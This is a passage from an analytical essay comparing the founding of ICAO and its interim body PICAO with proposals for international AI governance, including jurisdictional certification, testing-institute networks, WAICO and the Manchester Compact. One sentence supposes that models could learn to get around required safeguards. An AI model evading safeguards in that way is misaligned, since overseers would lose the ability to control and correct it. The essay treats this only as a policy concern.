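The dates in the table are little evidence of the rules' quality. The 54-week wait gave governments a chance to try the rules of the air before ICAO made them binding, which may have exposed mistakes, but we cannot tell from the dates whether it did. Similar intervals also do not mean that two texts needed similar amounts of work. ICAO's Council adopted the Annexes on licensing, the rules of the air and units on three consecutive days in April 1948, so its calendar probably affected the adoption dates as much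 as the state of each text did. A line-by-line comparison of PICAO's 1946 rules of the air with the 1948 Annex would be a better test of how much survived.

PICAO's contribution is easier to see in the organization ICAO inherited. The Interim Council had begun with officials on loan from Canada, but ICAO's Council started with an established staff, regional plans to carry out and expert proposals to review.

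## What do AI governance proposals borrow from ICAO?

AI governance proposals mostly borrow ICAO's present system for checking on governments. ICAO sets minimum standards and audits each state's oversight of aviation, and authorities in large markets then restrict airlines from states that fall short. In the most detailed proposal, an international AI organization would similarly assess governments' oversight of AI companies, and states that passed would restrict trade with those that did not. ICAO began its audits only in the 1990s, and the main proposals do not cover how PICAO prepared the first standards and staff.

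### How an ICAO standard reaches an airline

ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Its standards take effect through decisions by governments, which David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz describe in the ICAO chapter of Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of studies of existing institutions and their lessons for AI. The process has four steps:

1. ICAO's Council adopts a standard, and states write it into their own laws and regulations.
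2. ICAO's auditors check whether a state's rules comply with the Annexes. They do not inspect airlines or airports, which national authorities regulate. ICAO publishes the reports and flags any significant safety concerns.
3. Some governments make their own assessments as well. The FAA puts a country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not.
4. A government that finds another country deficient can restrict that country's airlines. The European Union also bans individual airlines that it considers unsafe.

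Market access can depend on ICAO's standards even without an audit. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), Chinese law recognizes foreign crew licences and airworthiness certificates only if they were issued under requirements at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention sets the same condition, but the Interim Agreement did not include it.

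The audits are much newer than the standards. The FAA started its assessments in 1992, and ICAO's mandatory audits began in 1999, 52 years after ICAO came into being. Before that, ICAO depended largely on states to report where their own rules differed from its standards, which PICAO's members had not been required to do.

### The downgrade of Mexico

In May 2021 the FAA moved Mexico from Category 1 to Category 2, after an audit found that the country did not comply with ICAO standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing services to the United States but could not add new ones. US airlines could no longer sell tickets on Mexican flights under their own codes. The FAA restored the higher rating in September 2023 and said it had given Mexico's aviation authority technical help to meet the standards.

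The penalty was fairly mild, but it gave Mexico a good reason to improve its oversight, because the United States is the world's largest market for air services. It would have put little pressure on a country whose airlines had no plans to fly there. The penalty also took some business away from US airlines, so the FAA had to accept some harm to companies it regulates.

ICAO had written the standards, but the FAA audited Mexico against them, chose the penalty and decided when to lift it. Mexico took more than two years to regain its rating, and its airlines kept flying their existing US routes throughout.

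Countries with fewer resources may need more outside help. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States gave training there, and France, Britain and Singapore provided courses, as Trager and colleagues describe.

### The International AI Organization

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) modelled on ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (which sets rules for shipping) and the Financial Action Task Force (which sets rules against money laundering). The IAIO would cover civilian AI, meaning everything except systems built under a state's direct authority for military, intelligence or similar purposes. It would certify "state jurisdictions (not firms or AI projects)", an approach known as jurisdictional certification.

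To obtain a certificate, a state would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and show that it could reliably enforce them. The standards might require it to license:

- the development and deployment of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations;
- companies that train models above a set amount of computation;
- data centres above a set size, for example 1,000 specialized chips, which could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies.

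The organization would adjust the computation threshold over time, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount.

Certified states would refuse to import goods made with the help of AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export AI chips and other inputs to uncertified states. In a stricter version, a state would have to put these trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified.

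Suppose countries A and C have certificates but country B does not, and a carmaker in C designs a car with a model trained in B. A would have to turn the car away, even though C is certified. The carmaker would probably switch to another model, which would give B's AI companies reason to press their government to seek a certificate. The FAA's rating of Mexico had a much narrower effect. It limited Mexican airlines and their US partners, but not Mexican factories whose goods travelled on those airlines.

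| | Aviation today | Proposed IAIO |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the assessment | A state's oversight of aviation | A state's oversight of AI |
| Result | Published audit report | Certificate, granted or refused |
| Who restricts access | Governments that choose to | Every certified state, in the stricter version |
| What they restrict | Air services | Goods made with AI, and exports of AI inputs |
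| Who inspects companies | National authorities | National authorities, or the IAIO if a state asks |
| Legal form | UN agency created by treaty | Open; possibly a private non-profit body |

The IAIO would be considerably stronger than ICAO. ICAO reports on how well a state complies and leaves other governments to decide how to respond. The IAIO would decide whether or not a state complies, and in the stricter version certified states would have to act on that decision.

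Certifying states also helps to protect trade secrets. An international inspector who examined a leading AI company closely enough to judge its safety might learn how to copy its methods. Under the proposal, each government would inspect its own companies, and the IAIO would mainly examine the governments. Some risk would remain, because the people who write the standards may also need to know the latest methods. Small states could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them, which would save them the cost of building an expert agency.

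*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the report by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major states could found the IAIO and agree on its standards, then use trade restrictions to encourage others to join. ICAO also began without some important states, but its founding members did not use trade restrictions to bring them in.

### Other proposals, from 2023 to 2026

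The report by Trager and colleagues helped establish ICAO as a model for AI, but Erdélyi and Goldsmith had already proposed an organization with the same name. *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), a review for the Institute for Law and AI, describes their proposed International AI Organisation as a forum for discussion and standard-setting that would have started with informal, non-binding rules.

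Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49 proposals for AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. They place ICAO in the model for coordinating policy and regulation, alongside bodies such as the World Trade Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. A body of this kind might write detailed rules, help states apply them, or certify industries or countries.

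Microsoft took a more limited lesson. Its foreword argues that choosing a single institution to copy matters less than the functions AI governance needs, and it cites ICAO for one of these, setting global standards. These early works were not fully independent of one another, since Villalobos and two Microsoft employees also co-authored the IAIO report.

More recent works also tend to combine ICAO with other models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals for hybrid institutions that take some functions from ICAO and others from the IAEA, the UN's climate science panel or the physics laboratory CERN. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites ICAO and its maritime counterpart for common standards, risk-based oversight, accident investigation and compliance audits. It also warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate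 existing institutional models".

An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, draws on ICAO in discussing the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. It presents ICAO's authority as coming from expertise, in a field where safety depends more on agreement among practitioners than on diplomatic bargaining. PICAO's record only partly supports this. Its experts quickly agreed on the rules of the air, but expertise alone did not settle the disputes over units and radio navigation. The article does favour a broader arrangement for AI, though, with an intergovernmental organization in which experts and civil society take part, and a general treaty followed by more specific obligations.

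### What the proposals leave out

Trager and colleagues do not mention PICAO or any interim period. They date ICAO's founding to 1944, although it did not exist until 1947. They recommend that governments agree on the structure of an AI regime within six months of a global summit, and support this by noting that 52 governments negotiated the Convention in about a month.

The chapter by Heffernan and Schwartz comes closer, because it quotes the American invitation's plan for an interim council, but it then goes straight to ICAO and never names PICAO. It also misdates the conference to September 1944, when the United States sent the invitations. In another chapter of the same report, Christopher Llewellyn Smith does describe a provisional body, CERN's Provisional Council, which drafted CERN's founding treaty before the permanent organization came into being in 1954.

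Maas and Villalobos mention a preparatory commission for the organization meant to enforce the nuclear test ban, and how an informal trade arrangement slowly grew into the World Trade Organization. They do not mention PICAO in their main text. Writers on AI governance thus know that some international organizations had provisional or informal beginnings, but have overlooked ICAO's.

The omission makes ICAO's system look quicker to build than it was.

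| Step | Date | Time since the Chicago Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Governments sign the Convention | 7 December 1944 | None |
| The Convention enters into force | 4 April 1947 | Almost 28 months |
| ICAO adopts its first Annexes | April 1948 | 40 months |
| Earliest date for states to apply them | 1 January 1949 | Almost 49 months |
| The FAA starts assessing other countries | 1992 | About 48 years |
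| ICAO starts mandatory audits | 1999 | 54 years |

Trager and colleagues could answer that the comparison with Chicago is fair for the structure of the regime, which is all their six months cover, though not for the standards. They also point out that an IAIO would not need a treaty to give it powers, because states would enforce its decisions through their own trade laws. If governments founded it without a treaty, they could avoid the long wait for ratifications that made PICAO necessary.

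The proposed AI bodies would still need standards before they could certify anyone. ICAO was able to adopt its first Annexes about a year after it came into being because ICAN, the Chicago Conference and PICAO had already done much of the drafting, and because it inherited PICAO's staff.

Trager and colleagues do expect some preparation, in which national regulators would share good practice and exchange technical experts while governments and civil society worked towards agreement on minimum standards. But they do not say who would employ the drafters during this period, or how long the first standards would take. They observe that a small number of private companies have most of the necessary expertise. This makes finding drafters harder than it was in 1945, when governments had their own aviation specialists to lend.

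States could not restrict market access to enforce PICAO's recommendations. They gained that power only under the Convention, by which time experts had revised most of the standards at least once. If the IAIO's founders restricted trade from the first day, they would be enforcing rules that few governments had tried.

### Slow decisions

ICAO is slow because it needs agreement among 193 states. Heffernan and Schwartz write that bureaucracy and politics between governments can prevent it from responding quickly to urgent safety problems. Individual governments, not ICAO, had to ground the Boeing 737 MAX. Britain also acted on its own in 2015, when it stopped flights to and from Sharm el Sheikh after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

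Aircraft emissions have been harder still. The European Union lost patience with ICAO's progress and extended its own emissions trading scheme to foreign airlines. ICAO eventually agreed on a compromise scheme that is voluntary through 2026 and mandatory from 2027. As of 2024, China and Russia had refused to commit to the voluntary phase, and the EU was threatening to apply its own scheme again if ICAO's scheme fell behind schedule.

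AI standards might need to be revised much more often than aviation rules. Maas and Villalobos report a similar concern from Ho and colleagues, who proposed a different AI standards body and expected it to have trouble updating its standards fast enough and persuading states to take part.

Heffernan and Schwartz reply that ICAO is imperfect but better than the alternatives. Governments set its aims and approve the results, while experts work out the details in a less political setting. This arrangement has produced standards for collision warning systems, flight recorders and the transport of dangerous goods.

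Trager and colleagues answer differently, suggesting that the IAIO could revise its standards faster if it were a private non-profit or a partnership between governments and private organizations. They acknowledge that such bodies often have trouble gaining legitimacy, citing ICANN, the private organization that manages internet domain names. This answer also concedes much of the criticism, since it keeps ICAO's audits but may give up its intergovernmental form.

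### Enforcement by other states

Critics also often point to ICAO's dependence on its members for enforcement. In a chapter on international organizations in general in Microsoft's report, Julia Morse argues that outside enforcement can be powerful, but only works if the states or markets doing it have clear incentives to punish offenders. A government might hesitate to ban a major trading partner's products over the AI used to design them.

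The stricter version of the IAIO is meant to solve this problem. If a state had to adopt the trade restrictions to get its own certificate, enforcement would follow unless governments acted to avoid it. Trager and colleagues say that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation. They admit that the stricter version would be harder to launch, and that the departure of one major market could cause others to drop the requirement or leave.

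Detection may be a bigger difficulty. A foreign airliner has a registration mark and has to land at an airport, where officials can refuse it entry. A car gives no visible sign of which AI model its designers used. Trager and colleagues recognize that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to need further development. They point to methods of marking digital files and tracking them through a supply chain, but a finished car may contain no file from the model that helped design it.

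The restrictions would also have to satisfy international trade law. Trager and colleagues argue that the restrictions probably could, because trade agreements allow measures to protect life, health and national security. A World Trade Organization panel would still consider how much the restrictions contributed to safety and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. A ban on goods as remote from the danger as cars could be difficult to justify on those grounds.

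### How good is the evidence from aviation?

Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers, as evidence that the aviation model works. Flying became much safer, but these figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from ICAO, because aircraft, engines and navigation equipment also improved between 1944 and 2019. ICAO's mandatory audits, the part of the system that the IAIO would copy most closely, existed for only the last 20 years of that period. A better test would compare countries' accident rates before and after an audit or a downgrade.

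The same report acknowledges that much of aviation's safety record comes from national regulators, regional bodies, airlines and airports working together, with ICAO setting common minimum standards. An AI organization that copied ICAO's audits would have fewer experienced national regulators to build on.

Trager and colleagues also warn that the great powers' interests differ more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power, which would make the IAIO harder to govern. The warning is reasonable, but the great powers also disagreed about aviation at first. They disputed traffic rights, and the Soviet Union stayed out of ICAO for many years.

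## Could a provisional body set AI standards as PICAO did for aviation?

A provisional body could probably agree on how to test AI systems and report accidents involving them, but it would have much more trouble setting limits on what the systems may do. PICAO started with a signed treaty, usable draft standards, members that needed compatible rules, and a host government that paid its first bills. As of late 2026, an AI body would have only some of these advantages. AI models are also improving so fast that a standard written at PICAO's pace could be out of date before governments applied it.

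Governments have begun three AI efforts that cover parts of what PICAO did for aviation: a network of testing institutes, a treaty organization in Shanghai, and a British plan for an agreement among the G20.

### The network of testing institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the closest match to PICAO's technical divisions, because specialists from government institutes do its work. UK AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They founded the network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They renamed it after meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement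 and evaluations driven forward*.

At San Diego, the members, companies and technical organizations discussed automated tests of AI models, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reported a "preliminary consensus". In July 2026, NAAIMES (2026) issued a best-practice document on third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test AI models.

These documents are advice. PICAO also gave advice, but its members had promised in a treaty to apply it as rapidly as possible, and no similar promise covers best-practice documents. The network is also much smaller than PICAO and does not include China.

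### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed an agreement to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. The members are mostly from Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a SESEC bulletin on Chinese standards policy for European readers.

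China's legislature ratified the WAICO agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO had 38 founding members (Cao and Sun, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, 2026).

The WAICO agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, as the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras explains in a commentary on its articles. The Chicago Convention needed 26, half the number of states at the conference. The same proportion of WAICO's founding members would be 19. The low threshold makes the permanent body easy to start, so WAICO's founders did not need a second, easier treaty for a temporary body like the one the Chicago delegates wrote. A signatory still has to ratify before it can vote, so WAICO could open with very few members.

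That matters because of the voting rules. WAICO's Council, its decision-making body, can meet when two thirds of all members are present. It must try to reach consensus, and if it cannot, a decision needs two thirds of the members present and voting. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes could carry a decision in an organization of 29 members, and one vote in an organization of three. Both figures are one too low. With 29 members, at least 20 must attend, and 13 of 20 votes is 65 per cent, just short of two thirds.

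| Members | Minimum present | Votes needed if all of them vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 |

Abstentions could lower these numbers, because international bodies usually don't count members who abstain as "present and voting". If five of the 20 abstained, ten votes would be enough. In a meeting of two, if one member abstained, the other's vote would be enough. Magliveras's concern about very small majorities is therefore reasonable. In the Interim Council, by contrast, an abstention had the same effect as a no vote.

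The first few members will also have unusual influence, because the Council has yet to adopt rules of procedure and financial regulations, and later members will inherit whatever it decides. If only three governments had ratified, two of them could settle these matters.

WAICO's functions extend well beyond standards and include training, scientific cooperation, support for open-source AI, and matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it. The agreement limits the organization to civilian uses. The agreement lists "technical standards", governance rules and development strategies as things for members to "align and coordinate".

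### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement on AI safety, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
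- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves good purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The Compact has no text, members or staff yet, so it is at about the stage aviation had reached when the United States issued its invitation in September 1944. Its main advantage is that both the United States and China belong to the G20. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that it would need both, but neither is certain to join. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (Enikos, 2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles.

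### Which of PICAO's advantages does AI have?

PICAO's experts knew how their drafts could become standards, because the Chicago Convention already contained a procedure for adopting standards and required states to declare departures from them. WAICO also has a signed permanent treaty, but Magliveras's account of its articles includes neither provision. He thinks WAICO could still produce binding principles without a further treaty. No permanent treaty has been signed for an AI body that includes the United States, and Magliveras sees no discussion at the United Nations of a treaty to regulate AI. An interim AI body might therefore keep producing drafts that nobody had the power to adopt.

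A provisional AI body would at least have some material to start from. Besides the NAAIMES document, there are American draft practices for automated tests, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has principles, a definition of AI and a system for classifying it. But PICAO inherited twelve annexes of detailed rules, many based on ICAN rules that pilots and inspectors had used for two decades. The drafters at Chicago could write a right-of-way rule because pilots already knew how to avoid each other. The AI drafts mainly cover how to describe and measure systems. They don't cover how to make a powerful system safe, because nobody can explain that yet. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, quotes a letter of 29 November in which the heads of the AI Security Institute told Burnham that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers want.

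The need for compatible rules is also weaker for AI than for aviation. Two pilots who follow different rules may collide, whereas a company facing different AI laws in two countries has to do extra paperwork or may keep its product out of one of them, but the product still works. Völkerrechtsblog lists this "compliance confusion" among the problems of fragmented regulation, along with developers' temptation to move to the country with the weakest rules. The second problem is closer to PICAO's trouble with traffic rights than to its work on signals, since a government may gain investment by having laxer rules than its neighbours.

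Measurement is an exception. If British and Japanese institutes test the same model with different tools and time limits, neither can rely on the other's result, and the developer has to go through both tests. Every government gains from a common method and gives up little, much as with the rules of the air.

Compliance would be harder to see than in aviation, where other crews and controllers notice when an aircraft turns the wrong way. Outsiders can see whether an AI company has published a safety report, but they usually can't tell whether the report is complete or whether the company tested its most capable model. Burnham's third guardrail and the NAAIMES work on evaluators both address this. For now, much depends on the companies' consent. Burnham asked them to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation.

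A Völkerrechtsblog post argues that ICAO's standards are nearly universal because Article 38 of the Chicago Convention requires states to declare any differences from them. This overstates Article 38's role, since states that don't follow the standards also risk losing market access. But an AI body could easily copy the requirement, and PICAO's experience suggests that it should do so from the start.

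In 1946, the United States was eager for other countries to use its radio systems, and its officials demonstrated them to anyone who came. Governments now share their AI testing methods similarly. Burnham has offered the AI Security Institute's capabilities to other countries, and the US institute published its draft testing practices for comment. Access to the leading models is less secure. Shortly before Burnham took office, Manthorpe wrote in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that the Trump administration's decision to cut off access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, had caused "a major panic among non-US thinkers". Even a temporary restriction would give other governments reason to doubt that their institutes could keep testing American models. A country that bought an American landing system in 1947 could keep using it, but an evaluator that loses access to a model cannot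 check whether it meets a standard.

### A host that pays, and a host that keeps control

Money is probably the easiest condition to meet. China hosts WAICO, and under the agreement members will pay annual contributions based on the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, which coordinates international mail. With the Council's approval, WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals, provided that this does not distort its purposes. Britain's latest budget put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the government did not say how much was for testing.

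A generous host can cause problems of its own. The Global Partnership on AI, which Canada and France promoted and 15 founding members launched in 2020, had expert centres in Montreal and Paris that oversaw its working groups. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024) describes what went wrong:

- Other members felt that the two founders controlled the substantive work.
- Foreign governments found it almost impossible to pay money to a centre that belonged to another government.
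- To attract members, the founders had suggested that contributions would be minimal, voluntary or in kind. The uncertain budget led to frequent changes of staff.
- Experts thought they would help make policy, while several governments wanted them only to supply practical tools.

In July 2024 the OECD announced that the Global Partnership on AI would merge with the OECD's own AI work. The partnership had grown to 29 members by then, so it did not fail for lack of members.

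Canada's help to PICAO was useful partly because it ended so soon. Once Canadian officials had prepared the first session, the Interim Council took over, with leaders from other countries and contributions from all members.

Brookings recommends that any new body should plan on at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. PICAO's $1.9 million in 1946–47 is worth very roughly $30 million today, based on US consumer prices. An AI body that relied on existing institutes for its experts could probably manage with less, but someone would have to pay for the computing power and staff the tests require.

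### How much would AI change while the drafters worked?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026 METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours.

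At that rate, the time horizon after *t* months is 27 × 2^(*t*/3.6) hours. The table applies this to four periods from PICAO's history.

| Period | Months | Doublings | The 27-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninety days' notice of a draft | 3.0 | 0.8 | 48 hours |
| PICAO's first day to approval of the rules of the air | 8.7 | 2.4 | About 140 hours |
| PICAO's whole existence | 21.9 | 6.1 | About 1,800 hours |
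| Approval of the rules of the air to adoption of Annex 2 | 25.6 | 7.1 | About 3,800 hours |

If the trend continues, over a period as long as PICAO's, models would go from doing tasks that take people about three working days to doing tasks that take about a working year. The trend could slow down or speed up, and a longer time horizon does not make a model more dangerous by the same factor. But the projection shows which kinds of standard would be risky to write.

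Suppose the drafters circulate a rule requiring developers to notify governments before releasing any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, and allow ninety days for comments. On the present trend, public models would pass 40 hours in about two months, before the comments were due. By the time the rule took effect, it might cover every new model from the leading companies, including ones that no longer worried anybody. Models would pass a limit of 160 hours in about nine months, slightly longer than PICAO took to approve the rules of the air.

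Fixed sets of test questions have a similar weakness, because a test stops being useful once every new model passes it. A list of required safeguards could become outdated even faster if models learn to get around them. The proposal for an International AI Organization already allows its computing power threshold to be adjusted.

A reporting format could last much longer. An incident report needs to identify the model and its version, what it was doing, which systems it could reach, who noticed the problem and what harm followed. These details are relevant for a model of any ability. Aviation's oldest rules have lasted for the same reason. The rule that an aircraft with right of way must keep its course and speed does not depend on how fast aircraft fly, so it still applied after jets arrived.

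Test procedures fall somewhere in between. Drafters could require evaluators to record how many attempts a model had, which tools it could use and whether its safeguards were on. They could also set a method for replacing tests that had become too easy. Those rules might remain useful for years while the tests changed every few months. Some procedures would still need revision, for example if tasks became too long for evaluators to repeat several times.

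This suggests splitting the work. Governments could have the full ninety days to study definitions, reporting formats and rules for conducting tests. That time is important for states with few experts. A smaller technical group could revise thresholds and test questions every month or two, and each version could expire automatically. ICAO divided its rules similarly, putting detailed instructions for controllers into procedures that ranked below its Annexes. However, the group that set the thresholds would have a great deal of power, and most governments would see its decisions only afterwards.

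### The case for an interim body

The main argument for an interim body is that a full treaty would probably take too long. The Chicago Convention took 667 days longer than the Interim Agreement to enter into force, which is about six doublings at METR's rate. Burnham told Parliament that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If he is right, governments may need shared incident reports and comparable tests well before a treaty is ready.

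An interim period would also give governments practice before any country restricted trade on the basis of the rules. They could learn which tests gave consistent results and which reports companies failed to file. PICAO's first texts needed a second round of work, and draft AI standards surely would too.

Brookings advises the United Nations against building a new organization when it could adapt an existing one. That advice fits the PICAO model fairly well, because NAAIMES already has specialists who could serve as technical divisions. The G20 governments could give the network's drafts political support by promising, in the Manchester Compact, to apply them where practicable and to publish any differences. That would be a modest commitment, comparable to Article XIII of the Interim Agreement combined with Article 38 of the Convention.

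China's absence from the network would be the largest gap in this plan. PICAO allowed former enemy states non-voting seats at technical meetings. Chinese experts could join work on incident reports or test methods on similar terms, which would partly fill the gap. China might well refuse a seat without a vote, especially now that it has an organization of its own, so it would be better to offer equal participation in a few technical groups.

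### The case against one

Provisional rules can give a lasting advantage to whoever is ready first. The American radio systems that PICAO's experts chose in 1946 remained in ICAO's standards for decades, although the original recommendation was not binding. In AI, a few companies have most of the expertise, and the first common tests would probably reflect how those companies already work. The companies could then comply at little extra cost, while a newcomer might have to change its methods or buy the established firms' tools.

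Governments have similar incentives. NIST reported that the consensus reached at San Diego reflected many of the US institute's ongoing efforts, and promised that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. This is normal for a government agency, but it gives countries that did not take part reason to distrust the result. At the launch of WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI could not be governed by "a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO has a similar problem, because its three earliest members could write rules for all the others.

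An interim body might also harden the division between the two groups. International aviation managed without the Soviet Union for more than twenty years, but an AI safety agreement without China would leave out one of the leading developers. If one group adopted the network's drafts as standards and the other adopted WAICO's, companies and governments would invest in each, and merging them later would be expensive. ICAN and the American states were divided in this way before the war, which left a set of rules that did not cover the largest aviation power.

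Governments might also treat weak international rules as a reason to postpone stronger national ones. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for more oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks dragged on, Britain, which called for the Compact, would have neither an agreement nor a dedicated law. PICAO may have slightly slowed ratification of the Chicago Convention in the same way, but aviation technology was changing slowly, so a few months' delay did less harm than it would with AI.

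The most serious danger is false reassurance. A model could pass every test in a provisional standard and still behave in unexpected ways after release. According to the AI Security Institute's letter, there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques can keep more capable systems safe. An interim body could reduce this danger by publishing test results without certifying any model as safe.

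Entrenchment is easier to limit if the rules expire. PICAO had an end date, but its recommendations did not, and experts carried many of them into the Annexes. An AI body could make each test standard lapse after six months unless members voted to renew it. Established companies would still benefit from having helped write the first version, but they would have to defend it against alternatives twice a year.
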